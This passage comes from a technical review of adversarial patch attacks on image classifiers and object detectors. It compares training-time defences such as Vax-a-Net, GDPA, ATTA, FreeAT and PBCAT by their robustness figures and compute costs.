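| Inception-v3 | 25% | 1.4 | 54.1 | 23.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10% | 9.3 | 75.0 | 60.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 25% | 2.3 | 64.2 | 35.0 |

The defence clearly helps against direct optimization, particularly with smaller patches. But when patches covered 25% of the image, the defended VGG-19 was less than a third as accurate against directly optimized patches as against old ones. Both kinds of patch hide the same amount of the image, so the difference comes from their content. A second attack, which favours natural-looking patterns, gave similar figures. Clean accuracy did not suffer, and Inception-ResNet-v2's rose from 78.8% to 80.3%.

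These figures are probably still too high, because every test patch aimed at one of ten target classes, apparently the same ten that the generator used in training. Under 10% patches, the defended VGG-19 gave 5.3% of images the target label, 41.0% the correct label, and the remaining majority some other wrong label. Many of those other errors would have occurred without a patch, but an attacker who accepts any wrong label could optimize for them directly, and nobody tested this.

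Gittings and colleagues also printed a patch for the class "potpie" and photographed it 126 times with various objects. The original VGG-19 classified 84 of the photos as "potpie" and nine correctly, while the defended version classified five as "potpie" and 71 correctly. They seem to have used the same printed patch for both, so the defended version was tested against an old patch.

### Generating the location as well

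Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (GDPA), feed the image itself to the generator, which outputs an image-specific patch and a place for it. An encoder turns the image into a list of features $h$. Two small networks, $G_P$ and $G_L$, then compute the pixels and the coordinates:

$$\delta=\tfrac12\tanh(G_P(h))+\tfrac12,\qquad (l_x,l_y)=\tanh\big(G_L(h)/\beta\big).$$

The $\tanh$ function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so the pixels stay between 0 and 1 and the patch stays inside the image. GDPA lets the patch shift by fractions of a pixel and interpolates between neighbouring pixels, so the loss changes smoothly with the location. The backward pass gives a gradient for $l_x$ and $l_y$, so GDPA needs no trial passes.

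Learning the patch's location makes the attack considerably stronger. On an undefended face classifier, patches covering 2% of the image succeeded 76.4% of the time at learned locations and 58.8% at random ones. Learning the location is sensitive to $\beta$, though. With $\beta=3000$, patches covering 5% of the image succeeded 88.4% of the time, but with $\beta=100$ they got stuck in the corners and succeeded 15.6% of the time. They probably got stuck because $\tanh$ is nearly flat at its ends, which leaves almost no gradient to move the patch back.

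Li and Ji trained on faces of ten people, on US traffic signs and on 10,000 ImageNet images. The training patches were 70×70 pixels on 224×224 images and 7×7 on the 32×32 signs. The table gives each trained model's accuracy, in percent, under three attacks optimized against that model. The second comparison is Wu and colleagues' method, DOA, using an exhaustive location search. LaVAN is an earlier attack that optimizes a small visible patch.

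| Test attack | Steps | Start | Ordinary training | DOA | GDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured spectacle frames on faces | 300 | Best of five plain colours | 0.0 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| Stickers at fixed places on traffic signs | 1,000 | Random noise | 24.3 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| LaVAN on ImageNet, 5% of the image | 50 | Not stated | 0.1 | 50.6 | 53.2 |

The 50 steps for LaVAN come from the paper's general attack settings. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 76.6% to 62.2%, about the same drop as with DOA.

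GDPA is a fast attack, but training with it can still take a lot of compute. The generator attacked 470 faces in 2.76 seconds, while 50 steps of PGD took 108.31 seconds. Li and Ji report no training times, but they trained for 1,000 epochs on faces, 5,000 on traffic signs and 100 on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues ran DOA on faces for five epochs. If a forward pass and each of the two gradients count as one unit, GDPA used 5,000 units per training face, excluding the generator's own passes. DOA with 50 attack steps uses about 5,300 units with the exhaustive search and about 700 with the shortlist (our calculation). GDPA might have needed fewer epochs, but as published, it used almost as much compute as the slower version of DOA and about seven times as much as the faster one.

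### Robust only to the generator?

A generator of fixed design can output only some patches, and one trained with a single step per batch finds only some of those. For image-specific patches,

$$\max_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(A(x,G_\phi(u),r)),y\big)\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta,\,r}L\big(f_\theta(A(x,\delta,r)),y\big)\Big],$$

and training lowers only the left-hand side. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, describe this as a trade-off: a large class of attacks is hard to train against, while the worst attack in a small class does not represent the worst attack overall. They trained classifiers against a small attack network that adds noise. On handwritten digits, the classifiers also resisted one-step gradient attacks fairly well. On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks remained very effective.

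Random inputs do not guarantee variety either. For a given model and target class, suppose that $\ell(\delta)$ is the average loss that the generator tries to minimize. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\ell(G_\phi(z,t))]\ge\min_\delta\ell(\delta),$$

and the generator reaches the minimum by returning the same best patch for every $z$. Hayes and Danezis did get different noise patterns from different inputs, but with a high structural similarity, which approached 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Vax-a-Net's target classes force the generator to make at least one kind of patch per class, much as the fixed targets do in MAT.

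Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier with a generator that received only the image. The classifier was 94.53% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but 0.01% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. When the generator also received the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, accuracy under the same attack was 51.17%, compared with 47.04% for PGD training. Under 100 steps, the accuracy of the classifier trained with this second generator was 47.72%. The gradient shows how the current classifier responds to changes in a particular image, which the generator's weights can reflect only roughly. Computing the gradient takes another forward and backward pass, but an epoch took 617.5 seconds, less than half as long as with PGD training.

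Neither patch method feeds gradients to its generator, yet neither failed so completely. Vax-a-Net defends against universal patches, which a generator can learn without information about each image. Li and Ji did test GDPA against image-specific patches, using DOA's attack on its face classifier with patches covering 10% of the image. Accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 88.1% for the model trained with DOA. This is evidence against the objection, but Li and Ji specify only 50 attack steps and mention no restarts. Rao and colleagues' models also looked robust at 50 steps but lost much of their accuracy at 1,000. GDPA's 1,000-step test used stickers at fixed locations, so it did not include a long attack that could also choose the patch's location.

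Another GDPA result also needs a stronger test. The GDPA face classifier was 94.5% accurate under PGD noise of up to 16/255, almost as good as a model trained on such noise, while the DOA models fell to 0%. Li and Ji suggest that patches in many places add up to something like whole-image noise during training. But their PGD attack used steps of 20/255, larger than the total change allowed, so it could not make fine adjustments. When the limit rose from 2/255 to 16/255, accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points for the GDPA classifier and 1.1 for the noise-trained model. Tests with smaller steps and a search without gradients would show whether this robustness is real.

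### Making generators more varied

An extra loss term can reward a generator for varied output. *NAG* (2017) trains a generator to cover a distribution of universal noise patterns, and according to Hayes and Danezis, its objective includes a diversity term to keep it from settling on a few. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) describes a similar term in L2L-DA, a training method whose generator refines its noise repeatedly. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017) instead proposes training several generators for different target classes on saved versions of the model, so that the model faces a changing set of attackers.

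Hamm and Mehra instead add a penalty to the defender's loss, based on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the generator's weights, so that the generator's next step raises the loss only slightly. This lowered the worst error from 89.7% to 36.4% on handwritten digits with the strongest noise, but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10. All these ideas come from work on noise and would need testing with patches.

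### Generated patches in 2025 and 2026

Vax-a-Net remains the usual example of this approach. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) calls it the first training-time defence against patches, although Wu and colleagues had published DOA a year earlier. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) cites it for training with generated patches.

*IPG* produces patches for training faster, without using a generator network. It optimizes a patch on a small random sample of images for 200 epochs, saves it, then draws a new sample and continues from the same patch. On an Nvidia RTX 4090, this produced 25 patches against the YOLOv5 detector in 112.55 hours, or 4.5 hours each, while one conventional patch took 49.40 hours. The average success rate fell from 66.9% to 60.0%. *IPG* reports that training on these patches makes the detector more robust. At 4.5 hours per patch, the method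 is too slow to make patches for each batch but is suited to filling a pool before training.

Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many small steps, can also make patches. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on object detectors that uses one. As of October 2026, no study seems to have trained a model on such patches. The many steps would make a diffusion model slow inside a training loop. Making the patches in advance would avoid this, but the training would then have the weaknesses of a fixed pool.

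## Reusing patches and gradients across training steps and epochs

A generator stores what it learns about attacks in its weights, but a trainer can also reuse attack work more directly by keeping patches or sharing gradients. To keep patches, the trainer saves the patch made for each image and continues optimizing it when the image returns in the next epoch. To share gradients, the trainer updates the patch using the same backward pass that updates the model, so the attack needs no extra passes. Both ideas come from work on faint adversarial noise. PBCAT applies gradient sharing to patches, but as of October 2026 no published study seems to have saved a separate patch for each training image and resumed optimizing it in later epochs.

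### Resuming each image's attack

Resuming an attack from the previous epoch works only if the model has changed little since then. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* by generating adversarial noise against models saved in the three previous epochs and applying it to the current model. The noise had nearly the same effect on the saved and current models, with ratios above 0.93 for both errors and loss. Noise transferred less well between models trained separately from different random seeds.

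They then spread an attack over several epochs, taking one step in each. On CIFAR-10, ten such steps raised the loss as much as 12 steps of ordinary PGD against a single model. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 40 such steps matched 35 ordinary PGD steps.

Their training method, ATTA, works as follows:

1. The trainer pads every training image with a border and stores a copy with a little random noise.
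2. When the image comes up, the trainer applies the same random crop and flip to the clean image and to the stored copy.
3. The attack takes $K$ steps from the stored copy. The limit on the noise still applies to the difference from the clean image.
4. The model trains on the result.
5. The trainer reverses the crop and flip and stores the new noise for the next epoch.

On CIFAR-10, the trainer also discards all stored noise every ten epochs, because the model changes quickly early in training and noise from that period is of little use later.

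The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with noise of up to about 8/255, and training time on one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. Ordinary training took 55 minutes.

| Training | Clean | 20 steps of PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 93.2 | 22.3 | 435 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.5 | 47.1 | 2,027 |
| FreeAT, 8 repeats | 85.5 | 47.7 | 640 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 85.7 | 51.0 | 134 |
| ATTA, 10 steps | 83.8 | 54.3 | 690 |

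ATTA with one step was 15 times as fast as ten-step PGD training and gave a more robust model, but reuse explains only part of the speed-up. Ten-step ATTA took a third as long as ten-step PGD, even though both need the same number of passes per update. The PGD baseline probably trained for longer, since it used its inventors' code and settings, while ATTA ran for 40 epochs. The remaining speed-up of about five times comes from cutting ten steps to one, which stored noise makes possible.

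When Zheng and colleagues reused the noise without reversing the crop and flip to realign it, accuracy under attack fell from 51.0% to 42.6%. Accuracy was 41.6% when they left out crops and flips.

On ImageNet, with noise of up to 2/255, training with ATTA took 97 hours on one graphics card. The model's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 43.5%, about the same as with FreeAT, but its clean accuracy was lower (60.7% vs. 64.4%).

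Other researchers have kept using the idea for adversarial noise. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) also carries gradient information from one epoch to the next. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) lists two later methods, from 2022 and 2023, that start each attack from perturbations found earlier in training.

### Storing a patch for every image

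Memory is no obstacle to doing the same with patches. A 24×24 colour patch has 1,728 values, so at one byte per value, patches for the 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet need about 173 megabytes. Noise over the whole 64×64 image would need 1.2 gigabytes. For full-sized ImageNet, 84×84 patches for 1.28 million images need about 27 gigabytes, which fits in the main memory of a large workstation.

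One byte per value is too coarse for some attacks, though. It stores brightness in increments of 1/255, or about 0.004, so rounding would erase any change to a pixel smaller than half of that. Five steps of 0.0001, the smallest step size in MAT, change a pixel by at most 0.0005 and would be lost. Four bytes per value would avoid this and bring the Tiny ImageNet total to 691 megabytes.

Crops and flips affect a patch differently than they affect noise. If the trainer pastes the patch after cropping, the patch stays whole but the object beside it moves. The crops in ATTA's CIFAR-10 experiments can shift the picture by up to eight pixels between epochs. A flip puts the object's other side next to the patch. Any part of the attack that depends on exact alignment with the object then stops working, but the parts that work at any position remain effective.

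To keep the alignment, the trainer could store the patch's position on the original image and crop and flip the image and patch together, as ATTA does with noise. Each image would then carry its patch in the same place for the whole run, and the model could learn where to expect the patch on familiar images. It would probably not overfit as badly as Rao and colleagues' fixed-location model, because different images would still have patches in different places. The trainer could limit the overfitting by moving the patch and restarting its optimization every few epochs.

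If the trainer instead draws a new location each time, the stored patch gradually comes to work anywhere on its image. This is feasible in principle, since MAT also moves its stored patches at every use and they remain good starting points.

The larger problem is that each patch would receive few attack steps. In 75 epochs with $K=5$, a patch tied to one image gets 375 steps, while each of MAT's 1,000 shared patches gets 37,500. With one step of 0.01 per epoch, a pixel would need 100 epochs to cross the brightness range. Stored patches would also be used less often. With batches of 128 images, an image returns after about 780 model updates, compared with about eight for a patch in MAT's pool. Zheng and colleagues' ratio of 0.93 suggests that noise remains effective over that gap, but nobody has measured this for patches. Larger steps and better starting points, such as image crops, would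 help with both problems.

### Taking both gradients from one backward pass

Shafahi and colleagues published FreeAT in 2019. It repeats each batch several times. In every repeat, a single forward and backward pass gives the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the attacked pixels, and the trainer updates both. Written for patches, one repeat is

$$(g_\theta,g_\delta)=\nabla_{\theta,\delta}\,L\big(f_\theta(A(x,\delta,r)),y\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,g_\theta,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_\delta)\big).$$

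With eight repeats of each batch, FreeAT runs for one-eighth as many epochs, so it uses the same total number of passes as an ordinary run. PGD with seven attack steps also uses eight passes per batch, but it updates the model only once, on the finished attack, while FreeAT updates it eight times, mostly on unfinished attacks. Each FreeAT attack step also follows a slightly outdated gradient, as in the shared-pass version of UAT.

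FreeAT doesn't reset the perturbation between batches. This is the same warm start that UAT uses for universal attacks, but it is harder to justify for image-specific noise, because the noise left over from the last batch was made for different images. A reviewer quoted in *Free adversarial training* (2020), a page of notes on the method, found this carry-over unjustified.

FreeAT adds almost no overhead per update, but it still takes more compute overall when ordinary training could stop much earlier. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that FreeAT needed more than ten hours and over 200 epochs to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, while ordinary training can take minutes. In measurements by Zheng and colleagues, FreeAT took almost 12 times as long as ordinary training.

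Sharing the pass can also cause practical problems. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which uses attacked images to improve ordinary accuracy, reports that simply recycling the gradients made training unstable. The problem involved batch normalization layers, which rescale features using averages. Training used the current batch's averages, while the attack used averages accumulated over earlier batches, so the two gradients came from slightly different computations. Using the current batch's averages for both also caused problems, because they leak information between images, which the network could use to classify images without learning to resist the attack.

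### How PBCAT makes its training patches

Li and colleagues apply FreeAT to object detectors and combine patches with faint noise. Their main experiments use Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, trained on COCO. Each batch goes through eight repeats, and the patches come about as follows:

1. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The trainer places a square at random within the object's box, usually near the centre, with sides of about 28% of the box's diagonal. If the patch were always in the same place, the detector could use it to work out where the box is.
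2. The trainer divides the square into 64 sub-patches, averages the size of the pixel gradient in each, and keeps the 32 with the largest averages. The backward pass has already computed these gradients.
3. Pixels in the chosen sub-patches move by one signed step of 8/255. The noise over the whole image moves by 4/255, which is also its limit.
4. The detector trains on the image with both changes added, and the same pass gives the gradients for the next repeat.

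PBCAT's general formula allows a patch pixel to change by the whole brightness range, but the experiments limit the change to 64/255, about a quarter of that range. Eight steps of 8/255 are just enough to reach this limit. PBCAT also adds the patch to the picture instead of pasting it over, so the object remains partly visible underneath. Its training patches are therefore much weaker than a printed patch, which can replace black with white.

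The published pseudocode sets the patch and the noise to zero only once, at the start of training, so a pixel may already be at its limit when a new batch begins. Read literally, the pseudocode also averages the pixel gradient over the batch, which would make all images share one pattern. This may be shorthand, but it matters for reproducing the method, because a shared pattern would be closer to UAT than to image-specific training.

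### Where the robustness comes from

The main test attack, AdvPatch, places one universal patch on every person in a photograph and optimizes it to lower the detector's highest detection score. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a person's clothes with a pattern, and AdvCaT uses only camouflage patterns. Li and colleagues optimized the attacks directly against each defended detector. The table gives AP50 for persons in percent. The two versions without gradient selection use whole squares unless noted in the table.

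| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Noise alone | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches alone | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Noise and patches, no gradient selection | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Noise and a random half of the sub-patches | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

(For PBCAT under AdvTexture, the paper gives both 60.2 and 63.3.)

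PBCAT does best under every attack, and its AP50 on clean pedestrian photographs is 95.4%, less than one point below the undefended detector's. Much of its robustness against patches comes from noise training, which alone raised AP50 under AdvPatch by 18.8 points. Adding patches raised it by another 16.7 points and choosing sub-patches by their gradients added 4.8, but training on patches alone gave no protection.

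The failure of patches alone is surprising, because Pavlitskaya and colleagues' driving detectors gained a lot from five-step patch training without noise. The low brightness limit cannot fully explain this, since noise of only 4/255 worked much better. Li and colleagues argue that the noise keeps the detector from overfitting to patches. This fits the collapse that Zhong and colleagues saw in one-step training against sparse attacks, where the model resisted only the attack it was trained on. To check for the same problem here, the patch-only detector could be tested on the kind of patch it was trained on. If it resisted those patches, it had overfitted. Otherwise, the training patches were probably too weak or the training too short.

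The selection results are also hard to explain. Choosing half of the sub-patches at random gave 59.0% under AdvPatch, worse than using whole squares and only slightly better than noise alone. Training on scattered pieces of a patch seems to work poorly unless gradients select the pieces.

Other settings matter just as much. The score under AdvPatch was 51.3% when keeping 30% of the sub-patches, 77.6% when keeping 50%, and 63.0% when keeping 70%. Using 16 sub-patches instead of 64 gave 78.3% under AdvPatch but lowered AP50 under AdvTexture by about ten points. Enlarging the squares to sides of 42% of the diagonal raised the score under AdvPatch to 80.4%, but sides of 57% lowered it to 63.4%. The paper gives one value per setting, so some of these differences may be chance. It also compares the settings on the same attacks that it uses for the main results, so the chosen settings may do less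 well on other attacks.

### Textures, other detectors and stronger tests

PBCAT's most impressive results are against textures, because none appeared in training. These results depend heavily on gradient selection. Without it, adding patches to noise training helped against AdvPatch but lowered AP50 under AdvTexture and AdvCaT.

The pattern is less consistent on other detectors. For FCOS, a single-stage detector, AP50 under AdvPatch was 53.9% with ordinary training, 29.9% with noise training and 58.0% with PBCAT. PBCAT was therefore only four points better than ordinary training against AdvPatch, although it was far better against both textures. For DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT raised AP50 under AdvPatch from 2.4% to 56.3%, but AdvTexture still reduced it to 16.8%. Both detectors were trained with a patch limit of 32/255, half the limit used for Faster R-CNN.

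Li and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN on all 80 COCO categories with a separate patch for each object, optimized for 200 steps. AP50 was 18.4% with ordinary training, 30.7% with noise training and 37.8% with PBCAT. PBCAT's improvement over noise training is smaller here than under AdvPatch. As the tests on Rao and colleagues' classifiers showed, 200 steps are too few to show how well a model resists a much longer attack.

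Li and colleagues tested each of the three PBCAT detectors on patches made against all three, and each detector lost the most accuracy to the patches made against it. This is evidence against masked gradients, because if a detector's gradients had been useless for making patches, patches made against another detector would probably have done more damage.

Under AdvPatch, PBCAT's lead over defences without adversarial training is also smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text lists SAC as the best of these defences, with 57.1%, but the paper's table gives 64.4% for Jedi, which looks for regions with unusually dense information and repaints them. PBCAT's lead is therefore 13 points rather than 20. Jedi and SAC both failed almost completely against textures, with AP50 below 3%.

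### What PBCAT costs

Li and colleagues describe the cost of PBCAT as comparable to standard training, but the times they report compare it with noise training, which also uses FreeAT. On eight Nvidia RTX 3090 cards, the hours were:

| Detector | Noise training | PBCAT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 34 | 44 | 29% |
| FCOS | 26 | 38 | 46% |
| DN-DETR | 32 | 48 | 50% |

They attribute the extra time mainly to selecting patch locations on the CPU, and expect it to shrink if the selection runs on the GPUs. This is plausible because the selection needs no extra passes through the detector.

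The PBCAT paper doesn't report how long ordinary training takes. PBCAT runs for 48 epochs, counting each of its eight repeats, so it makes six rounds through the photographs. Faster R-CNN is commonly trained on COCO without attacks for 12 or 24 epochs, so PBCAT probably uses two to four times as many passes as ordinary training. Running a PGD search at every update would take even more passes if that run also lasted 48 epochs.

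The times also exclude pretraining the backbone, the part of the detector that extracts features from the image. PBCAT starts from a backbone already trained against noise on ImageNet, which Li and colleagues consider necessary. FreeAT needed about 50 hours on four P100 cards, or 200 card-hours, to train an ImageNet classifier, while PBCAT's own training takes 352 card-hours on newer cards. A trainer can download a ready-made backbone for common networks and use it for many detectors, but Li and colleagues left out the YOLO detectors because none was available for them.

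A hardened backbone seems to matter most against textures. Another noise-training method without one reached 54.6% under AdvPatch, close to the 56.1% in the table, but only 1.4% under AdvTexture, compared with 30.5%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the backbone may not explain the whole gap.

Li and colleagues also did not compare PBCAT's robustness with that of detectors trained with DOA, MAT or Rao and colleagues' location search. They regard these earlier patch-training methods as hard to adapt from classification, but MAT at least had already worked on a traffic-light detector. The most useful missing baseline is six epochs of PGD training with seven attack steps, randomly placed patches, and the same noise and backbone as PBCAT. It would use the same 48 passes per photograph as PBCAT, and would show whether eight model updates on unfinished attacks are better than one update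 on a finished attack.

### Hiding attacks and the shared loss

Pavlitskaya and colleagues object to FreeAT on the grounds that hiding attacks need their own loss. Their results with universal noise fit this objection. When they used the noise to raise the detector's training loss, the detector mainly reported false objects, which also raise that loss. To hide the real objects, they had to lower the loss for an image labelled as empty instead.

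They are right that one backward pass cannot serve two losses, because it computes the gradients of a single number. But a second loss removes only part of the saving, since both losses can come from the same forward pass. By the earlier rule of thumb, an ordinary update takes three units of work, and a hiding loss adds one more for its backward pass to the pixels. The update then takes 1.33 times the compute of an ordinary one, compared with 1.67 times with a separate attack step. It also needs more memory, because the trainer has to keep the results of the forward pass until both backward passes are finished. Pavlitskaya and colleagues suggest adapting gradient reuse to models with two losses, but neither they nor Li and colleagues test this.

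The objection also applies less clearly to their patches than to their noise. The patch attacks they illustrate simply raise the ordinary loss, and the patches both hid real objects and created false ones. A shared backward pass would have been possible for such patches.

PBCAT's patches are made only to raise the detector's own training loss, while AdvPatch and both texture attacks are designed to hide people. Adding PBCAT's patches to noise training still raised AP50 under AdvPatch from 56.1% to 72.8%. A detector can evidently become more resistant to hiding attacks without training on hiding patches, at least when it also trains on noise.

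It is still unclear whether a hiding loss would work better. The detector trained on patches alone gained no robustness against AdvPatch, possibly because its training patches were optimized for the wrong goal. Training a version of PBCAT with each loss would answer the question. If the hiding loss turned out to be much better, a trainer could also separate the attack from the training entirely, as Bayer and colleagues do. They freeze the detector's weights while optimizing each patch and use the objectness score as the loss, but the attack then again needs its own passes.

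### Follow-ups since PBCAT

No study published by October 2026 seems to have re-tested PBCAT or compared it with MAT. The most relevant new evidence is a stronger attack on the noise training that PBCAT builds on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, optimized every pixel of a clothing texture without AdvCaT's restriction to camouflage. Against a Faster R-CNN trained on noise of up to 4/255, this texture reduced AP50 to 5.97%, compared with 93.72% for a random texture. In Li and colleagues' tests, noise training had kept AP50 at 30.5% and 39.6% under the two weaker texture attacks. The study's nine defences did not include PBCAT, whose texture scores might also fall sharply under this attack.

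The same study gives a reason to test larger patches. One defence, which limits unusually strong features inside the network, kept AP50 above 53% with patches of the usual size but did no better than the undefended detector when the patches were 1.5 times as wide. PBCAT's published AdvPatch results cover only the usual size.

In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) combine adversarial training with a filter. The filter splits the image into coarse and fine detail and blurs regions where the detail is unusually strong before detection. An attacker can avoid the filter by using fainter patterns, but the detector has been trained on noise and should resist those better. They report an AP50 more than 21 points above earlier defences under adaptive attacks. They used an existing noise-trained detector,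 but one trained with PBCAT would be an obvious replacement because the filter works on the image before it reaches the detector.

Gradient sharing also remains in use for faint noise. The SORA method still runs a separate attack step, but it extends the model's backward pass to the input and so obtains a second pixel gradient at almost no cost. Let $g$ be the gradient before the attack step and $g'$ the gradient on the attacked image. Teymourian and colleagues track

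$$v=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1},$$

which equals 1 if the gradient has not changed. While $v$ stays close to 1, the loss is nearly linear and SORA allows large steps. When $v$ falls, it shortens them. A related measure, the cosine similarity between the two gradients, started to drop about 50 batches before one-step training visibly collapsed on CIFAR-10.

PBCAT already computes a pixel gradient in every repeat, so a trainer could compare successive gradients in the same way and perhaps notice a collapse early. The comparison might be harder to interpret than in SORA, because PBCAT's weights also change between repeats and its patch pixels change much more than faint noise does.
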